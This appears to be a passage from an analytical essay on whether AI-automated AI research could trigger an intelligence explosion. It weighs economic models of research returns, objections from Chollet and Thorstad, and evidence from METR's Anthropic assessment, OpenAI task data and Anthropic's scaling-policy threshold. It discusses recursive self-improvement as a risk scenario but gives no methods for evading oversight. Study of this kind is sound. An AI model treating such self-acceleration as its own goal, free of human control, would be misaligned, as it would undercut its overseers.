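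In a reply the same year, Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argued that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about where the examples come from. The hard cases in step 2 can have any pattern, including ones designed so that every learner fails. Human behavior is one particular source of examples, and its structure may make it much easier to learn. Finding the shortest route through many cities is also NP-hard, yet programs have found exact solutions for routes through tens of thousands of cities.

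Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. A repaired proof would need a precise definition of "human-like" behavior and would have to take into account that real learning systems favor some patterns over others. A network that happens to favor the patterns found in human behavior could succeed where an arbitrary learner fails.

His objection is convincing. The theorem requires results only slightly better than chance, and LLMs already predict human text far better than that. No single system can strictly refute a theorem about how difficulty grows, but the success of LLMs suggests that human text isn't one of the hard cases. Even a repaired proof would have little bearing on superhuman ability, because a machine can surpass people without behaving like them, as chess computers do.

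### What would count against each side

The people who think AI needs new principles and the people who think existing methods will be enough should be able to say in advance what would change their minds. These results would be a fair test:

| Claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Superhuman AI needs a detailed theory of human cognition | AI that outdoes experts in most fields while cognitive scientists still disagree about the basics |
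| AI needs new principles of learning | An LLM with ordinary training and a file of notes that learns an unfamiliar job over several months as well as a new employee does |
| LLMs can't learn how the physical world works | An LLM that reliably loads dishwashers and does laundry in real homes it has never seen |
| Larger LLMs and more reinforcement learning are enough | Scores on judgment and household tasks that barely move through several much larger models |
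| Learning from experience alone will beat starting from human text | An agent of this kind that stays behind LLMs even with the same computing power |
| Learning human-like behavior is intractable | A learning method whose cost grows only moderately as the situations become more complex |

A limited version of the first result has already occurred in mathematics. The household task results in November's robot test count against the fourth claim, but the trend in Playground's figures supports it, so another year of results would be more informative than either.

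If a system combined both approaches, it would be hard to tell whose view it supported. Suppose a company starts with an LLM and adds a new algorithm that lets it keep learning by updating its weights. Sutton could attribute the system's success to the new principle, and Patel could attribute it to the human text. The company could find out by training one copy without the text and another without the algorithm, then giving both the same unfamiliar job.

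## Whether AI that does AI research will cause an intelligence explosion

If AI still lacks some principle of learning, AI systems may help find it, because they already do much of the work at the companies that build them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March.

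I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would follow once machines designed better machines, but he assumed that each improvement would be at least as easy to make as the last. Economists express that assumption as a number, usually called r.

### A model of the feedback loop

Let S be the quality of AI software, for example how much ability a company gets from a given amount of computation. Let R be the effort that goes into research. In the standard model, which economists first used for technology in general,

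growth rate of S = c · R^λ · S^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures the returns to effort. If λ is 1, twice as much effort makes progress twice as fast, and if λ is 0.5, only 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and effort stays the same, progress runs at half its old rate once the software is twice as good.

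While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Suppose instead that AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ−β), so progress accelerates only if λ is larger than β, which means the ratio r = λ/β must exceed 1.

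The table shows what happens if β is 1 and the first doubling of S takes a year:

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First four doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 12, 14.8, 18.2, 22.4 |

At r = 1.2, all the doublings together take about 7.7 times as long as the first, so S becomes infinite in less than eight years. At r = 0.7, software keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

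Progress can't become infinite, because chips can run only so fast and some problems have to be solved in order, however many researchers there are. Some kinds of improvement also have a low ceiling. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. So r has to fall below 1 eventually, but nobody knows how much software can improve before then, and even ten doublings would be a thousandfold improvement.

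The automated workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and that an AI agent uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day. That would be enough to do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as the best human researchers would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

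### Estimates of r

In principle, researchers can calculate r from historical data. If software has improved at a steady rate while research effort grew, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and r equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of effort. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume that both tripled each year, which makes r exactly 1.

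This result depends heavily on the figure for software. Cunningham and colleagues also list other estimates of how quickly algorithms improve, and each implies a different r:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining of small models) | 0.37 |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining of the largest models) | 0.83 |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1 |
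| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.14 |
| 10-fold (all stages of development) | 2.1 |

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made more careful estimates for Epoch AI in 2025. Their central values for three areas of AI research were between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues give the 90% intervals as 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third excludes values below 1. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each area, so they missed people in neighboring fields whose work helped.

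Chan and colleagues work out what the central estimates imply. With the average values, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. S becomes infinite less than two months after this tenfold speed-up, so the model must stop being realistic at around the time its predictions become most dramatic.

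In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a 2025 paper from the research group Forethought, Davidson and Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. They also estimate how much progress would speed up at the moment of full automation, and how far software is from its limits. They guess that there is about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress happening in less than one, but only about a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth. An r above 1 can therefore still lead to a fairly small explosion if software is close to its limits.

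These estimates could be too high because computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so some of the progress that economists credit to researchers' ideas may have needed bigger computers. For example, the network design behind LLMs helps a great deal in large models but much less in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which ability equals computing power multiplied by whichever is smaller, algorithm quality or computing power. If computing power stays at 1,000 units, better algorithms can raise ability to a million, but going higher requires more computing power.

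They could also be too low, because most cover only pretraining and leave out later stages such as reinforcement learning. They also treat a better AI researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones, although a thousand mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one who has the right idea. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes greater efficiency, which yields more research from the same chips, from greater capability, which shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. It leaves out the computing power that experiments use, which is where many skeptics expect the loop to fail.

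### Experiments need chips too

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and companies have a limited number of them. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) try to measure how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. They use the elasticity of substitution, σ, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1, and each is of limited use without the other if σ is below 1.

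The difference is large when one input grows and the other doesn't. Suppose a laboratory has equal weights on thinking and computing, and its thinking increases a hundredfold while its computing stays fixed. If σ is 2, its effective research effort rises about thirtyfold. If σ is 0.5, its effort only about doubles, and no amount of extra thinking could raise it further than that. In that case, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

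They estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that time. If computing is a good substitute for researchers, the companies should have used a lot more computing per employee. The companies did so, and the estimate of σ was 2.58.

But the experiments may have to grow with the models. A trick that works in a tiny network may fail in a huge one, so progress could depend on how many nearly full-sized experiments a company can afford. These became more expensive even as computing became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments this way, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their theory rules out negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra thinking would be useless without extra experiments.

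So the same data support opposite conclusions, and the data are poor, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. As they point out, this amounts to assuming that the number of full-sized experiments never changed, which is a serious problem for the second estimate. The first estimate is not secure either, because it fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing differently.

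In Whitfill and Wu's intermediate case, σ = 1, an intelligence explosion also requires r to be much higher than 1. If thinking and computing contribute equally to research, r has to exceed 2, because only half of the inputs grow with the software. None of Epoch AI's three central estimates of r is that high.

Companies can get around part of the problem by predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. A laboratory that can learn from experiments a thousandth of full size can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one at full size. But this is a one-time gain, so AI researchers would have to keep getting better at such predictions to prevent a bottleneck as models grow. They might well do so, since research can improve the methods of prediction.

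Training time also limits how quickly AI can speed up AI research. A large training run can take three months or more, and nobody can use the finished model to design its successor until the run ends. Companies can improve an existing model in the meantime, though it is unclear how much.

AI may also speed up only some parts of the work, and the other parts would limit the total gain, just as testing and adoption limit the gain from faster coding. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls at the part AI can't improve. They think AI will help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less in designing new kinds of network.

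### Chollet's objection: minds don't improve alone

The objections so far are only to the model's numbers. Chollet rejected the idea behind the model in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence belongs to a whole system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. Most people with exceptionally high IQs don't achieve anything exceptional, he wrote, because circumstances limit them too. He also argued that most human problem-solving ability is in books, tools and institutions, so a single brain can't design a better one, and civilization instead improves itself as a whole over generations.

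He also pointed out that self-improving systems already exist. Science, for example, produces better instruments and computers, which scientists use to do more science. Yet Chollet thought science advances at a roughly constant pace, even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially, because each discovery is harder than the last and larger groups are harder to coordinate.

Yudkowsky replied that this underrates how much brains matter, since a chimpanzee in human surroundings still doesn't learn physics. The IQ comparison doesn't help much either, since it covers only the narrow range of human intelligence.

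Chollet was probably right that an isolated machine wouldn't get far, but AI companies aren't trying to build one. Their models are trained on much of what people have written, and thousands of copies work alongside human staff in large data centers. In effect, an entire research organization might improve itself. His point about science, an early version of the claim that r is too low, is harder to answer. But human science is a weak test of that claim, because better instruments don't produce more scientists.

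### Thorstad's objection: growth rarely accelerates for long

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more detailed case in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He thinks an intelligence explosion would require fast growth to last a very long time, and that its supporters haven't given nearly enough evidence for such an unusual claim. He expects ideas to get harder to find, the part of any process that improves least to slow the whole process, and physical limits to end whatever growth remains.

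One of his examples is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Keeping it up took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. The method economists use to calculate r suggests that this is weaker evidence against an explosion than it sounds. If density doubled every two years for 43 years, it rose about three-million-fold while effort rose 18-fold, which puts r at around 5. Ideas got much harder to find, but each increase in effort still produced a far larger proportional increase in density.

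Chip research didn't explode, because denser chips don't do research. Thorstad also notes that exponential growth in computing has often produced only steady gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. If an AI's research ability grew that slowly with the quality of its software, R would rise by a smaller percentage at each doubling of S, and progress would eventually slow down whatever the value of r.

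This is probably his best argument, but it applies only to how capable each AI researcher is, not to how many there are. Software that is twice as efficient still lets a company run twice as many copies, even if none is cleverer. The explosion would then depend on whether many equally clever researchers can keep finding new ideas with a fixed supply of chips, which Whitfill and Wu couldn't settle.

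Chan and colleagues accept most of the obstacles that Thorstad lists. They think the evidence on these obstacles is mixed and sometimes indirect, but consistent with an intelligence explosion. Their group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Pachocki and Clark have more access to the relevant data than outsiders do, and also an interest in how people see their companies.

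### What METR found at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from inside the laboratories. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let them use its models for free.

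The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks. METR found that the models' AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

An AI system's score on such an index has risen roughly with the logarithm of the resources behind it. If the score starts rising by twice as many points a year, the growth rate of those resources has therefore doubled. This growth rate is what rises in the model of an intelligence explosion.

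The estimate isn't very robust. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. The drop means either that Anthropic's older models were better than their scores suggested, so the improvement since then is smaller, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. METR says it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

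METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current speedup, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration in the next year, but outsiders have to take its word on whether experiments are starting to limit progress.

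The redacted evidence still deserves some weight. METR isn't owned by Anthropic, and according to Mowshowitz, its team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Neither had Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. People are less likely to misread ambiguous data in favor of a conclusion they didn't expect.

### Anthropic's threshold and OpenAI's tasks

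Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety rules, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if automation is a plausible cause.

Anthropic's statements about this threshold changed within months. In August, it publicly described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic called it plausible that it had exceeded that factor. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 on one leading indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought the July models might already have crossed the threshold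 but agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

In early November, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it might be about to meet the threshold. In the amended filing of November 10, it said that it had met it. But Anthropic said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The claim is therefore a well-informed forecast rather than a second measurement to add to METR's.

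OpenAI has published two more detailed accounts of which work its systems can do. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes the first, which came out in September at the same time as Pachocki called for companies to slow down voluntarily. The second, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, followed on November 18. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

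Success rates varied widely by kind of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. If every project needs both kinds of work, the second will slow it down. The figures also depend on which tasks researchers give the agents. Researchers probably give agents harder tasks as they improve, so the rise from 23% to 46% may understate how much they have improved.

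Writing more code doesn't necessarily speed up research by the same factor. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, analyzed the eightfold rise in the amount of code that Anthropic's engineers ship. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, and each project needs a fixed amount of code, then even instant code could at most double the number of projects they finish. To ship eight times as much, they must also be writing code they would once have done without, perhaps to test many ideas they would have rejected untested. Those extra tests are useful, but probably less so than the ones they would have run anyway.

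### Why a speedup doesn't show that r is above 1

Progress can speed up a lot without an explosion. Suppose a new model quadruples research effort, and AI's contribution then stays at that level. If λ is 0.7 and β is 1, progress becomes about 2.6 times as fast. But by the time software is 2.6 times as good, new ideas are 2.6 times as hard to find, so with the same staff and chips, progress is back to its old rate. If λ were 1.2, progress would speed up more than fivefold at first, then slow down in the same way. Both speedups come from the increase in effort, and r makes a lasting difference only if better software keeps increasing that effort.

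Companies are also hiring, buying chips and moving the chips they have to new uses. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. That share can't grow a hundredfold again, because it can't exceed 100%. Some of the present acceleration may come from one-time changes like this. Cunningham and colleagues therefore call acceleration "self-sustaining" only if it would continue without growth in outside inputs such as human labor and training compute.

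Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives the best reason to think the feedback is already strong. She argues that doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling the work that researchers get done:

1. Training compute supplies part of the progress and isn't growing faster. Progress in algorithms therefore has to become about two to three times as fast.
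2. Algorithms depend on experiments as well as labor. If the two matter equally, labor has to increase by the square of that number, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, the necessary increase is perhaps tenfold.

This fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. Cotra's third step also means that AI's help must keep growing just to hold progress at its new speed. If progress stays at twice its old pace through 2027 without a faster supply of chips, better models must be adding substantially to research effort. A constant doubled pace would still not be an explosion, which requires AI's help to grow faster than ideas get harder to find.

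Cunningham and colleagues tried to test this directly. They calculated that acceleration sustains itself if each additional point on Epoch AI's index raises research effort by at least 15%. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. The company's researchers estimated in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive, or about 9% more productive per point. To reach the 15% threshold, AI would have had to make them more than nine times as productive over the same 16 points.

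The fourfold figure is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and productivity at human tasks is only part of research effort. But the gain per point seems to be rising. The 12-fold gain reported more recently would come to about 13% a point if it took 20 points, and almost 17% if it took 16. Anthropic may be much closer to the threshold than it was when Cunningham and colleagues chose their figures, but neither calculation is reliable enough to show that the company has crossed it.

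Slower economic loops can reinforce the software loop. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, the strengths of these loops add up, and progress accelerates only if the total exceeds 1. A software loop with a strength of 0.7 would fade by itself, but economic loops with a strength of 0.4 would raise the total to 1.1, and progress would accelerate. It would accelerate more slowly than with a software loop strong enough by itself, because people have to build chip factories and power plants.

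AI could also become far better at improving AI without becoming an expert in other fields, a possibility Tadepalli raised. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than an acceleration in everything. They add that a system that excels at narrow optimization might discover a better way to learn, such as continuing to update its weights while in use, and that progress would then quickly become broad.

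AI companies could settle much of the uncertainty about r. They know how much of their research spending goes to staff, experiments and running AI agents, but they don't publish the figures. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which a company randomly varies how much labor and computing power each team gets. This would be expensive, so they also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers would add almost nothing, a much larger automated workforce will probably run into the same limit.
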